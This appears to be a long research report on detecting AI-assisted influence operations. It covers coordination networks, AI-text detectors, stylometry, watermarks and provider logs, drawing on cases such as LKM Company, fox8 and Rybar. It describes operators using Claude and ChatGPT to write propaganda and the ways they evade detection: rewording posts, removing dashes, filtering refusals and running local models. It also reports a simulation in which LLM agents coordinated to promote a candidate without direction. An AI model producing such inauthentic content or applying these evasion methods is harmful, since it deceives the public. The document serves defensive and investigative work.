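The timing example assumed that people share links at random moments over ten hours, but most sharing happens soon after a story breaks. If the same 1,000 strangers shared each link at random moments within an hour of its publication, we would expect about 200 pairs to coincide within a minute on at least five of the 20 links by chance, instead of 0.003.

Fans and activists often coordinate their posts. A fan club may agree to post a hashtag at the hour a record comes out, and a charity may send its supporters a suggested message. Pacheco and colleagues note that share buttons on news websites also produce identical posts by people who don't know one another.

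The researchers expected operators to use language models to reword messages, so they looked for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order on the same day, a pattern that rewording would probably leave intact. The largest cluster on one day in October 2018 contained 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The users had presumably signed up because they wanted stricter gun laws. The accounts were certainly coordinated, and software wrote their tweets, but this resembles the campaign apps that Kunst and colleagues describe more than a network of fake residents. On the same day, the method also found two accounts promoting an online casino and two sharing a list of candidates that an animal-welfare group had endorsed.

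Pacheco and colleagues suggested comparing the real data with shuffled data. A program randomly reassigns which account shared which item, thousands of times, and records how similar each pair of accounts becomes by chance. The investigator then keeps only the links that are stronger than chance would produce. This is better than keeping a fixed percentage of links, because it can return none when there are none to find. But the test measures whether accounts behaved independently, and members of a fan club don't, so a more rigorous test will identify the fan club with more confidence.

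Researchers distinguish coordinated behaviour, which they can measure, from coordinated *inauthentic* behaviour, which requires them to know that the accounts are fake. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, studied 11 million tweets about Britain's 2019 general election. They classed accounts as coordinated if their links were in the top 1% by similarity, and said that the data could not establish whether any of these accounts were inauthentic. The accounts did little to spread the posts they shared. In contrast, several state-backed campaigns that Twitter had identified were at least as well placed to spread material as the most central accounts in their networks. A strong coordination score is therefore weak evidence that an operation mattered, or that there was an operation at all.

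### The LKM Company network

Investigators usually get past this problem by combining signals that have different innocent explanations. Anthropic's investigation of LKM Company, the French advertising agency with the fixed article format, is one example. Each of LKM's 70 or so fake news sites had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the articles and spread them. The sites concentrated on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and published at least 8,913 articles under the names of invented journalists.

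Someone who sorted these sites by viewpoint would have put them in opposing groups, because LKM supported different political sides in different places and sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. LKM also added political angles to stories that had none and moved stories into unrelated regions without their original context.

On 11 September 2025, the sites published near-identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The tone of the articles varied by region, and many X accounts shared the links. Anthropic treated this as a sign of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The similarity and timing alone were only suggestive, because honest newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency also publish near-identical stories within minutes of one another.

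The dates when the network appeared are harder to explain that way. LKM registered the websites' domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025, and many had AI-generated profile photographs. Independent newsrooms on six continents would not usually register their domains from the same country within ten weeks, or have commenters who mostly joined X during the same period.

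The strongest link between the sites was that they all ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment (one installation at a hosting service), whose identifier tied them to one account. Shared hosting can be innocent, since a web design firm might host many unrelated customers this way, but those customers would not publish the same article in the same three minutes under invented bylines. Anthropic could also see that one Claude account was producing the articles, which an outside researcher could not.

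Together, these facts make it very likely that the sites and accounts belonged to the same network, but they are weaker evidence of its purpose. The network's 318 articles about Congo mostly supported the Congolese government's position, but Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for them. It rated the network Category Two on the Breakout Scale and found no sign that the articles had reached an audience outside LKM's own sites and accounts.

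Creation dates help link accounts only when the operator made the accounts for the job. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan, and judged that the makers were probably storing them for later use. An operator who buys such accounts gets varied, older creation dates. Dormant accounts have no posts to analyse, but producing half a million of them still leaves patterns. Meta says that coordination patterns, structural anomalies or information from partners exposed the scam operations it described.

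### Recent experiments

Three recent studies test how well behavioural signals hold up, using quite different designs.

Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, compared how accounts change over time instead of looking for actions they share. Their program writes each account's history as a string of letters, such as T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply, with marks for pauses. It splits the string into sessions at each long enough pause, then measures how much each session differs from the next by how well the two compress together. Sessions that repeat the same pattern compress well. A second string records the kinds of content in each post, such as links or images. The program then uses twenty numbers to summarise how much the account tends to change, and labels it according to the known accounts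 with the most similar numbers.

The test covered 32 influence campaigns from Twitter's disclosures, each matched with an equal number of ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics. The measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged accounts that belonged to a campaign with the share of campaign accounts that the method found. A perfect F1 score is 1.

| Method | Mean F1 across 32 campaigns |
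| --- | --- |
| Change in behaviour | 0.88 |
| Similar activity times | 0.76 |
| Shared hashtags | 0.56 |
| Retweets of the same posts | 0.53 |

Accounts in the same campaign changed in similar ways, while campaigns differed from one another. Comparing behaviour change did not always score highest, however. For a campaign linked to Qatar, it scored 0.71, against 0.81 for comparing activity times. Activity times and shared retweets also did better on fox8, a botnet that posted text from ChatGPT, scoring 0.99 against 0.94 for behaviour change.

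The average of 0.88 probably overstates how useful the method would be for finding an unknown campaign. The program classified each account using the correct labels of all the others in the same campaign, which an investigator would not have at the start. The test groups were also half campaign accounts and half ordinary ones. In a more realistic group of 10,000 accounts with 100 from a campaign, a method that misjudged 12% of each kind would find 88 campaign accounts and wrongly flag 1,188 others, so about 7% of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign. These flags could still help investigators decide which accounts to examine first, but they would not justify removing them.

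Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested whether accounts controlled by language models would coordinate without a person directing them. They simulated a social network of 50 such accounts. Ten were operators that had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and 40 were ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the candidate. The researchers ran three versions of the simulation three times each, for 50 rounds per run. In the first version, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to review results and propose tactics, and a separate agent ranked the proposals to form a common strategy.

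| | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Joint planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of operators' reposts that boosted one another | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Density of links among operators (1 = every possible link) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in what pairs of operators reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Among the ordinary accounts, the overlap in reposts was 0.11 in every version. Agents that knew their teammates coordinated nearly as well as those that held meetings, and even a common goal produced a good deal of coordination. One agent's stated reason for reposting a message was that several teammates had already engaged with it.

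If agents drift into the same habits without a script, anyone who builds a coordination network can still see those habits. But a dense cluster is then weaker evidence that somebody planned the accounts' moves, and it might even arise among separately run agents with similar instructions. The exact figures should not carry over to real platforms, because an operator that looks for friendly posts will find its teammates quickly among 50 accounts but might not on a platform with millions of users.

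In most research on detection, nobody knows for certain which real accounts are coordinated. Researchers usually rely on lists of accounts that platforms removed, so they test detectors on the kinds of operation that platforms already know how to find. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) instead added their own campaigns to 1.07 million real messages, which they collected from 195 public Telegram channels between March and August 2025. They posted nothing on Telegram. Each campaign had five, ten or twenty fake channels. A model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel as cover and, in most campaigns, four more that pushed a fictional claim.

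Each detector's score was the probability that it ranked a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the detector compares | Score on the campaigns that suit it | Score on other campaigns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 (posts within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (posts spread over six hours) |
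| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four posts a day, even when reworded or translated) | 0.87–0.94 (one post a day making a vague claim) |

The posting-time result agrees with the arithmetic for strangers. Comparing meaning was much more robust and caught campaigns in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But 0.87 to 0.94 is worse than it sounds when almost all channels are real. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels in a quiet campaign would have found at most one fake.

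Lowering the threshold to catch the quiet campaigns would have flagged more genuine channels, and some kinds far more often than others. At the threshold where the meaning detector found 80% of the fake channels in the hardest case, it also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. It flagged 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels and 29% of those that collect reports from other sources, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, but the pattern makes sense because channels that relay the same agencies all day resemble a campaign. A platform that acted on such scores could penalise one political community much more heavily than another.

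Antonakaki and Ioannidis then replaced the real background with a simulated one, in which a single model played 100 of the channels. Every detector failed. The one based on meaning scored between 0.57 and 0.61, because the simulated channels were already about 40 times more alike than real ones. Some of them also repeated the campaign's claims after seeing them, and so looked like members. The campaign channels also published more cover material in this version, but the uniform background seems to have been the main cause of the failure.

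This is a warning to researchers who test detectors in simulations. It may also apply to real platforms if enough genuine users let the same few models write their posts. Real users have different interests and use different models, so the effect there would presumably be much smaller than 40-fold, though how much smaller is unknown.

### Whether behavioural detection still works

Meta stated in August 2026 that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective" against influence operations that use AI. It based this on the networks in its report, all of which used generative AI. This evidence leaves out any networks that Meta failed to detect.

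Meta's report describes only networks that its methods found. It is evidence that using AI does not reliably hide a network from Meta, but it does not show what proportion of networks Meta finds. If 100 networks were active on Facebook, the report would read much the same whether Meta had found 90 of them or ten.

The TeleTwin results make the objection more pressing because they show that an active campaign can escape the usual detectors. But they do not refute Meta's claim, which covers technical traces as well as timing. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used only public messages, whereas Meta also has data on logins, devices and payments. In the port-town example, the four shared phones would link the sixty accounts even if no two accounts ever posted in the same hour.

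Meta says its automated systems usually block Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them. But Meta has studied the campaign for four years and builds defences specifically against it, and Doppelganger keeps using brute force. Its record here is therefore weaker evidence of how well it would do against a new and careful campaign.

Comparing the networks that different investigators find would give better evidence of how many exist. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and the same method could work here. If Meta independently found 20 networks on Facebook in a given period, another investigator found 15, and five were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. Thirty of those would be on neither list. The method requires independent lists, but some networks come to a company's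 attention through outsiders. OpenAI's information led Meta to the International Burke Institute, and Anthropic first identified the radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers at the All Eyes on Wagner project. Companies would therefore have to record who found each network before they exchanged any leads. The estimate would also tend to be too low, because a network that is hard for one investigator to find is probably hard for the other.

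Meta describes the defenders' advantage as "likely not indefinite" and expects the next phase to depend more on scale and speed of adaptation than on the quality of content. The objection about missing networks also applies to these forecasts. Meta may be right that few operators yet use AI agents at scale. But if operations that use agents to run hundreds of distinct, patient personas were also the hardest to detect, their spread would not show up in Meta's reports for a while.

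## What the text reveals about who or what wrote it

Even if an operator carefully varies the timing and habits of its accounts, they still have to post text. Investigators may try to determine from that text whether a machine wrote it, which model wrote it, or which operator had it written. People often confuse these three inferences, but each needs its own evidence.

A detector might show that a language model probably wrote a comment against the port town's new terminal. To show that the model was Claude rather than Gemini, an investigator would need a mark that only one of them leaves, or a match in the provider's records. Neither finding would show that the marketing firm was responsible.

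| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Other explanations to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A machine wrote the text | A detector's score, or a model's refusal that someone posted by mistake | A person who writes formally or to a formula |
| A particular model wrote it | A watermark, or a match in the provider's records | A different model with a similar style |
| A particular operator had it written | A distinctive error or template, together with evidence about accounts and payments | Another customer of the same model, a copied template or a planted clue |

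### How detectors work

Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others need no such examples and measure how predictable the words are. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and it tends to give higher probabilities to words another model wrote than to words a person wrote. A third method is to ask a chatbot whether a person wrote the text.

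Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, give the formulas for two widely used measures of predictability. Fast-DetectGPT calculates

d = Σ (ℓ_t − μ_t) / √(Σ ν_t)

where ℓ_t is the log-probability that a model gives to the word that actually appears at position t. The terms μ_t and ν_t are the mean and variance of that log-probability if a second model had picked the word. A high d suggests a machine, because the words are about as likely as a model's own choices would be. Binoculars divides how surprising the text is to one model by how surprising a second model's predictions are to that same model. The division matters because an unusual subject makes any text surprising, whoever wrote it. A low ratio suggests a machine.

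Both measures add up small differences over many words, so they work poorly on short texts. If each word of a generated text is slightly more predictable than a person's would be, d grows with the square root of the length. A 25-word comment then gives a quarter of the signal of a 400-word article.

As with coordination networks, the user has to choose a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more machine-written text.

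### How accurate detectors are on short posts

The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero claim accuracies of 99.98% and 99.39%, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Independent tests support similar figures for long, wholly generated text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) matched 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 with passages from four leading models. The three commercial detectors tested wrongly flagged at most 1% of human passages from novels, news and résumés, and between 0.5% and 2.4% of those from product and restaurant reviews.

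In that study, only Pangram performed well on texts under 50 words. But according to its *Case Studies* page, Pangram no longer gives verdicts on texts that short, which include a great many social media comments. The company also advises customers against screening single sentences and templated writing.

Detection gets much worse when generated posts imitate a platform's style. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, compared 11,000 human tweets on divisive subjects with generated ones. GPTZero was correct about 95% of the time when GPT-4o wrote tweets from a plain description of a topic and a stance. After the researchers trained GPT-4o further on real tweets, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49%, no better than chance. People identified the source correctly only 61% of the time for the ordinary model and 54% for the retrained one.

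Zhou and Zhan found similar problems in posts about disasters. They extracted the facts from 3,000 real posts and used a model they had trained on other disaster posts to write a new post from each set of facts. They also made a lightly proofread copy of each human post and an emotional version of each generated one. The detectors scored between 0.40 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One detector built for social media flagged 39.0% of the machine posts and 37.8% of the human ones. The study did not include Pangram or GPTZero, so its results apply more to freely available detectors than to the best commercial ones.

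Retraining that detector on disaster posts raised its score to 0.82, but part of the gain came from quirks in how the researchers built their dataset. A simple classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length, hashtags, links and long dashes, scored 0.78 at telling original human posts from factual machine ones. When Zhou and Zhan removed most of these features from the data, the retrained detector's score on the same comparison fell from 0.73 to 0.59.

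Judging accounts instead of single posts helps a great deal. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had models imitate real Telegram and Reddit users in 17 languages and trained new detectors on the results (*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*).

| Test | Score (1 = perfect, 0.5 = chance) |
| --- | --- |
| Older detectors, single imitation posts | 0.60–0.70 |
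| Best new detector, single imitation posts | 0.97 |
| Best new detector, single posts from fox8, a real botnet | 0.72 |
| New detector, average of 20 posts per fox8 account | About 0.97 |

Averaging works because a detector's errors on individual posts partly cancel out. They would not cancel out if they came from a constant feature of a person's writing, such as the careful grammar of someone using a second language. Dawkins and colleagues note that detectors may raise more false alarms for some groups of people than others.

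The last result is also probably too optimistic for current operations. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that fox8 dates from 2023 and that its accounts had revealed themselves, so they were easier to spot than most. The human accounts in the comparison came from older datasets, while the bots mostly wrote about cryptocurrency, so differences in subject matter could explain part of a detector's score.

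When people edit what models write, the result may not fit a detector's "human" or "AI" category, so some detectors also have a "mixed" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT existed. False alarms were rare when only "AI" labels counted. When "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts also counted, GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold, and Pangram's also rose sharply. Good detectors can also disagree with each other. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero gave different answers on 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles. In 108 of those, Pangram detected AI and GPTZero classified the article as entirely human-written.

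### What a flag is worth among 100,000 accounts

Suppose a platform screens 100,000 accounts, of which 500 belong to an influence operation. Its detector flags 90% of the operation's accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It therefore flags 450 of the operation's accounts and 1,990 innocent ones, so only about 18% of the flagged accounts belong to the operation.

A detector that wrongly flagged only 0.5% of innocent accounts would do better, flagging about 500 of them alongside the 450. But this arithmetic assumes that every innocent user writes without AI, and many do not. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* describes a 2026 analysis of about a million posts that users of Pangram's browser extension scrolled past. *As social networks fill up with AI slop, trusted relationships and communities* quotes the average AI rate in that analysis as 13.8%.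 This figure is a rough guide because the analysis relied on Pangram's own detector, left out posts under 50 words and covered only posts seen by people who had installed the extension.

If 10% of the innocent accounts post AI text, the numbers change as follows:

| Detector | Operation's accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 2%; no innocent user writes with AI | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
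| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 2%; 10% of innocent users write with AI | 450 | 10,746 | 4% |
| Never makes a mistake; 10% of innocent users write with AI | 500 | 9,950 | 5% |

Even a perfect detector of AI text would be poor at identifying influence operations, because most of the people it flagged would be students, salespeople and others who have no part in them.

The share of AI-written text varies by platform and type of post. *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, from The Decoder, reports that the same analysis classed 41% of long LinkedIn posts as AI-written and 98% of Reddit replies as human-written. A cluster of machine-written replies on Reddit would therefore be more suspicious than a cluster of machine-written essays on LinkedIn. AI-generated text is also becoming more common across the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about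 one in four crawlable web pages contained it in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by about eight percentage points a year.

Signals in the text, like the behavioural flags, can still serve as leads. In the first version of the example, a flag raises the chance that an account belongs to the operation from 0.5% to 18%. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any penalty.

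### Stylometry after a model has rewritten the text

Stylometry identifies authors by their habits of style. Writers choose their subjects deliberately but pay little attention to how often they use words like "of", "but" and "which", so these small habits can reveal who wrote something. A classic measure, Burrows's Delta, compares texts A and B over n common words:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |z_i(A) − z_i(B)|

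Here z_i(A) is how many standard deviations text A's use of word i is above or below the average for a collection of texts. A small Δ suggests a common author. Newer methods add other features. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) combines measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, readability, meaning and overall style, and has a language model compare pairs of texts using those measures.

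Before language models, stylometry could help link accounts to each other and identify their operator. If one employee of the marketing firm wrote for twelve of the port town's invented residents, her writing habits might link the accounts, and a comparison with her own blog might identify her. Stylometry needs a fair amount of text from each account, because a few short comments contain too few common words to establish a habit.

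A language model that rewrites a person's drafts removes much of the stylistic evidence of who wrote them. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when language models rewrote personal narratives, 13 markers of style shifted in consistent directions and the texts became more alike. The largest changes were in common words and vocabulary, which stylometry relies on. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting pulled each text towards the average style of a group of writers, which made it harder to match texts to their authors. The performance of the strongest matching method fell the most.

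Rewriting posts with a language model can mislead an investigator in two ways. One employee's posts may no longer resemble her other writing, and posts by strangers who use the same model may start to resemble each other. An investigator who used the old methods to compare the style of rewritten posts might conclude that one person ran a hundred unrelated accounts. Translation has a similar effect, since a writer's habits with common Russian words do not carry over directly into English.

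Stylometry may still help to expose an impostor. The agent linked to the Iranian opposition movement MEK copied the style of a real activist, whose genuine posts are available for comparison. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that language models struggled to imitate the implicit styles of everyday authors. Newer models are presumably better at this, so a close match is weaker evidence of identity than it used to be.

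### From copied phrases to shared meaning

Investigators used to link many accounts by searching for an unusual sentence and seeing who else had posted it. Operators reused sentences because writing new ones took time, but a language model now writes them in seconds.

Comparing posts by meaning partly replaces searching for copied phrases. An embedding model turns each post into a list of several hundred numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. The investigator then calculates the cosine similarity between lists, as for shared links, and looks for accounts whose posts are unusually similar. In the TeleTwin experiment on Telegram, this method found reworded and translated campaigns that a search for identical text missed.

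But similar meaning is weaker evidence of coordination than identical wording. A hundred residents who dislike the terminal will all write that it will bring lorries and noise, although nobody coordinated them. The evidence is stronger when the shared content is arbitrary, such as the same wrong figure for the number of lorries or the same four arguments in the same order. A shared prompt can leave this kind of trace. In the LKM Company case, the wording of the articles varied, but their structure and number of internal links did not.

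Some operators also still copy existing text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined a sample of 36 articles on the website of the International Burke Institute, the fabricated think tank, and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site took one article from the Migration Policy Institute and credited it to an Australian professor of food science whose name resembled that of one of the real authors. Finding the originals shows that the institute's scholarship was false, but it does not reveal who assembled it.

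### Refusals, mistranslations and missing dashes

Some of the best textual evidence comes from operators' mistakes. The best-known early case is fox8, a Twitter botnet that Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, named after one of the websites it promoted. ChatGPT often began its refusals with a phrase such as "as an AI language model", and bots without a filter tweeted the refusals. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

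When the researchers checked 100 of these accounts by hand, 76 appeared to belong to people who were quoting ChatGPT or passing on its answers. But some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. The researchers searched for accounts that linked to those sites and found 1,140, which they named the fox8 botnet. These accounts followed one another, used stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Pairs of them replied to each other about twelve times as often as pairs of other accounts that had posted the phrase.

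The refusals showed that a machine had written some of the tweets, while the shared links and mutual following showed which accounts belonged together. Detectors of the time could not reliably tell the bots' tweets from people's. Ariyarathne and colleagues observe that the accounts can look normal individually and stand out only when compared with one another. Yang and Menczer did not identify the operator. Their method finds only careless operators, and a simple filter on outgoing posts would have defeated it.

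The Burke Institute made a subtler mistake when an article on its site referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call a government of the red, yellow and green parties the "traffic-light coalition", and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German speaker would be unlikely to use the word, so OpenAI concluded that someone had probably drafted the text in a Slavic language and machine-translated it. A Telegram channel linked to the same users promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", which also suggests the writer was not a native English speaker.

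The ChatGPT users behind the institute's social media posts had told the model to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. That instruction did not affect the Svetofor article, because OpenAI's models had not generated the site's articles. The operation was careful in only part of its work, which is probably common when several people and tools contribute.

The word points to a Slavic language, but not specifically to Russia, and an adversary could plant such an error to put the blame on someone else. OpenAI based its view that the accounts very likely originated in Russia on other evidence, including the operators' use of Russian in their prompts. Some real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

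Deleted dashes are a weaker clue. Many readers associate long dashes with chatbots, and some operators remove them. The user behind No Bell, the operation that placed articles about African politics, sometimes asked ChatGPT to write without them and to sound like a human journalist. In one article on a Ghanaian news website, OpenAI found that someone had removed the dashes after generation, leaving garbled sentences. OpenAI could be sure because it had the original text. An outsider would see only the garbled sentences, which a fault in the website's software could also cause.

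Long dashes and curly quotation marks are unlikely to remain a useful sign that a language model wrote a post. Trokhymovych and colleagues replaced them in most of their generated posts before training their detectors, because they expected real operators to do the same.

### Watermarks and open-weight models

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider builds into a model's output so that it can recognise the text later. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, with a new division at each position, and the model leans slightly towards the favoured ones. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. If half the vocabulary is favoured at each position, ordinary text of T words should contain about T/2 of them, and the test is

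z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

where g is the number of favoured words. Suppose the model picks favoured words 65% of the time. A text of 200 words then contains about 130 of them instead of 100, so z is 4.2, and unmarked text would reach that count less than once in 50,000 tries. A comment of 20 words contains about 13 instead of 10, which unmarked text matches or exceeds about one time in eight. As with detectors, an investigator would need to pool many comments from one account.

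A watermark is better than a detector at showing which model wrote a text, because checking it depends on a key that only one provider holds. Detectors are poor at this. Zhou and Zhan generated their disaster posts with a version of Qwen, Alibaba's model, and asked five models to judge who wrote them. Qwen did worst of those whose scores they report. Dawkins and colleagues found that a detector trained on one customised model's output was less accurate on a closely related one. But a watermark shared by all of a provider's customers does not identify which of them asked for the text, so the provider would still have to match the post to its logs.

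Watermarks also work only if the provider adds them and lets somebody check for them. Zhou and Zhan note that editing and paraphrasing may weaken the pattern, and people in mixed operations routinely edit the text.

Open-weight models limit watermarks more seriously, because people who run a model on their own machines control the software that produces the text. Yang and Menczer warn that malicious users could remove the watermark. Some of the largest operations run models this way. In early 2026 OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose reports described covert campaigns with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The campaigns used AI models that the staff ran locally, especially Chinese ones. The lack of a watermark in a post from such a campaign is not evidence that a person wrote it.

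## What the company that supplies the model can see

Someone reading a comment online can only estimate whether a language model wrote it, but the company that runs the model can search its own records of customers' prompts and the model's responses. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on such records in the cases above, and they often learned more from the operators' prompts than from the text the model produced.

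People explain their requests to a chatbot because they get better answers that way. The user behind No Bell, the operation that placed articles about African politics, had ChatGPT argue that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize and told it the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. OpenAI named the operation after this request. A reader of the finished article could only have guessed at the motive.

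A provider such as Anthropic may also see an operation early, while the operator is still planning the campaign and choosing its targets. Social media companies usually notice an operation once its posts are already circulating. After the campaign goes live, Anthropic depends on public sources and other companies to learn what happened to the text its model generated.

### Picking out the operators

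A single request rarely reveals an influence operation. In a discussion published by OpenAI (2026), Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations there, gave the example of an American who asks ChatGPT for a tweet supporting a candidate and posts it under their own name, which is legitimate. Someone associated with Chinese law enforcement could ask for almost the same tweet and post it from a fake American's account. Refusing all requests for political tweets would be excessive, so investigators have to look at the rest of the ChatGPT account's activity.

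Heavy use is easier for the provider to detect. In 2024 OpenAI found a customer whose program had the model answer the same tweet in one personality after another, apparently for hundreds of social media accounts. Nimmo pointed out that an operation of this size gives the provider a very strong signal and depends on a single point of access. When OpenAI banned the customer, the whole operation went offline for about ten weeks. Other operations have perhaps a dozen staff with a ChatGPT account each, and these accounts presumably stand out less.

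### Language, working hours, access and payment

Operators choose the language of a post to suit the persona, but they usually write their prompts in the language they work in. OpenAI banned a small group of accounts that drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts on behalf of a consultancy supposedly based in Hong Kong. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, while Hong Kong normally uses Traditional ones. They were mostly active during mainland business hours and connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location.

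Together, these three facts make mainland China by far the most likely origin, though none would be enough alone. The working hours could not distinguish the mainland from Hong Kong, because both keep the same time. Singapore also shares that time and uses Simplified characters, but people there can use ChatGPT without a VPN.

The time of a prompt is often better evidence of when a person is working than the time of a post, because a person has to be awake to type into a chat window, while a post may have been scheduled in advance. Albert Zhang, another OpenAI investigator, cited activity during Beijing business hours as one reason to doubt that the people behind an apparently American campaign against data centres were American. The timing of prompts sent by a program is much weaker evidence, because the program can run at any hour.

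The vocabulary in users' requests can further narrow down where an operation comes from. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a second group of accounts, "Tech and Tariffs", that wrote comments and cartoons against American trade policy. Its users also asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai, using terms typical of China's public security system. One user described the social media accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for paid or coordinated commenters. OpenAI still could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

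Access data is of limited use for identifying operators. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks Iran, so operators there connect through VPNs, and the provider records the VPN's address instead of theirs. Many ordinary people in those countries presumably do the same. Anthropic also found operators who used foreign phone numbers, rotated between accounts or went through third-party services that masked their addresses. In one of its hacking cases, the attackers stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks, so tracing that activity to the registered customer would have led to the victim.

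Payment records can connect an account to a named person, but providers seldom publish them. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes the best public example, which came from outside the companies. The research group INPACT found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions that led to a man who coordinated work in the Central African Republic for Politology. Politology is a Russian influence organisation that grew out of the network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group.

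Operators also identify themselves in conversation and in the files they upload. Anthropic removed three accounts that were planning propaganda campaigns for Iranian state bodies, including an organisation under the culture ministry. The users took care to hide their location when they registered, but then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their job was. Some of their documents had the institution's name in the footer. Anthropic also checked the individuals against public sources, which was sensible because a footer is easy to fake.

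### Matching a prompt to public posts

The most direct way to connect a customer to an influence operation is to find the model's output online. OpenAI did this for a group of ChatGPT accounts associated with Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI called the operation "Fish Food". The users mostly wrote prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of the output appeared under Rybar's own name, but the main user also generated batches of short English comments that had no obvious connection to Rybar.

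The user once entered a single prompt and ChatGPT returned seven tweets. OpenAI's investigators searched for the wording and found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

Such a match could be a coincidence, especially if the text is short. Suppose each word the model wrote had, on average, a one in two chance of being chosen, given the prompt and the words before it. If another customer entered exactly the same prompt, the chance of getting the same 25-word tweet would be 1 in 2^25, or about 1 in 34 million. For a five-word comment it would be 1 in 32. An exact match on a very short comment is therefore weak evidence, while six matches of ordinary length from one batch are close to conclusive.

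The investigator also has to check that the model wrote the text, and that it did so before anyone posted it. If a user pasted in an existing tweet and asked for a translation or a tidier version, the tweet would appear in the logs even though the user had no part in writing or posting it.

This kind of match links accounts that otherwise have little in common. One prompt linked all 15 pairs among six accounts, regardless of their posting times, opinions or creation dates. The same method exposed a staged conversation on Telegram. Four channels posted texts that one user had requested together, with the second post quoting the first and the fourth quoting the third. To a subscriber, the channels would have appeared to be reacting to one another.

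The prompt can also provide evidence of a connection. In August 2025 the main user pasted in an article that accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova, and asked for comments about it. Three Telegram channels then posted three of the comments, each with a link to the article. The article came from REST Media, an outlet that independent researchers had already connected to Rybar.

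The matches do not show that the ChatGPT user ran the six X accounts. OpenAI could not confirm how the texts got from ChatGPT to X, and the accounts sometimes posted material that its models had not written. One account had more than 600,000 followers and got over 150,000 views for its tweet, while another had 827 followers and got 57 views. A single team could run both, but the user could also have been supplying posts, for money or out of sympathy, to people who run their own accounts. In that case, banning the user from ChatGPT would leave the accounts in place.

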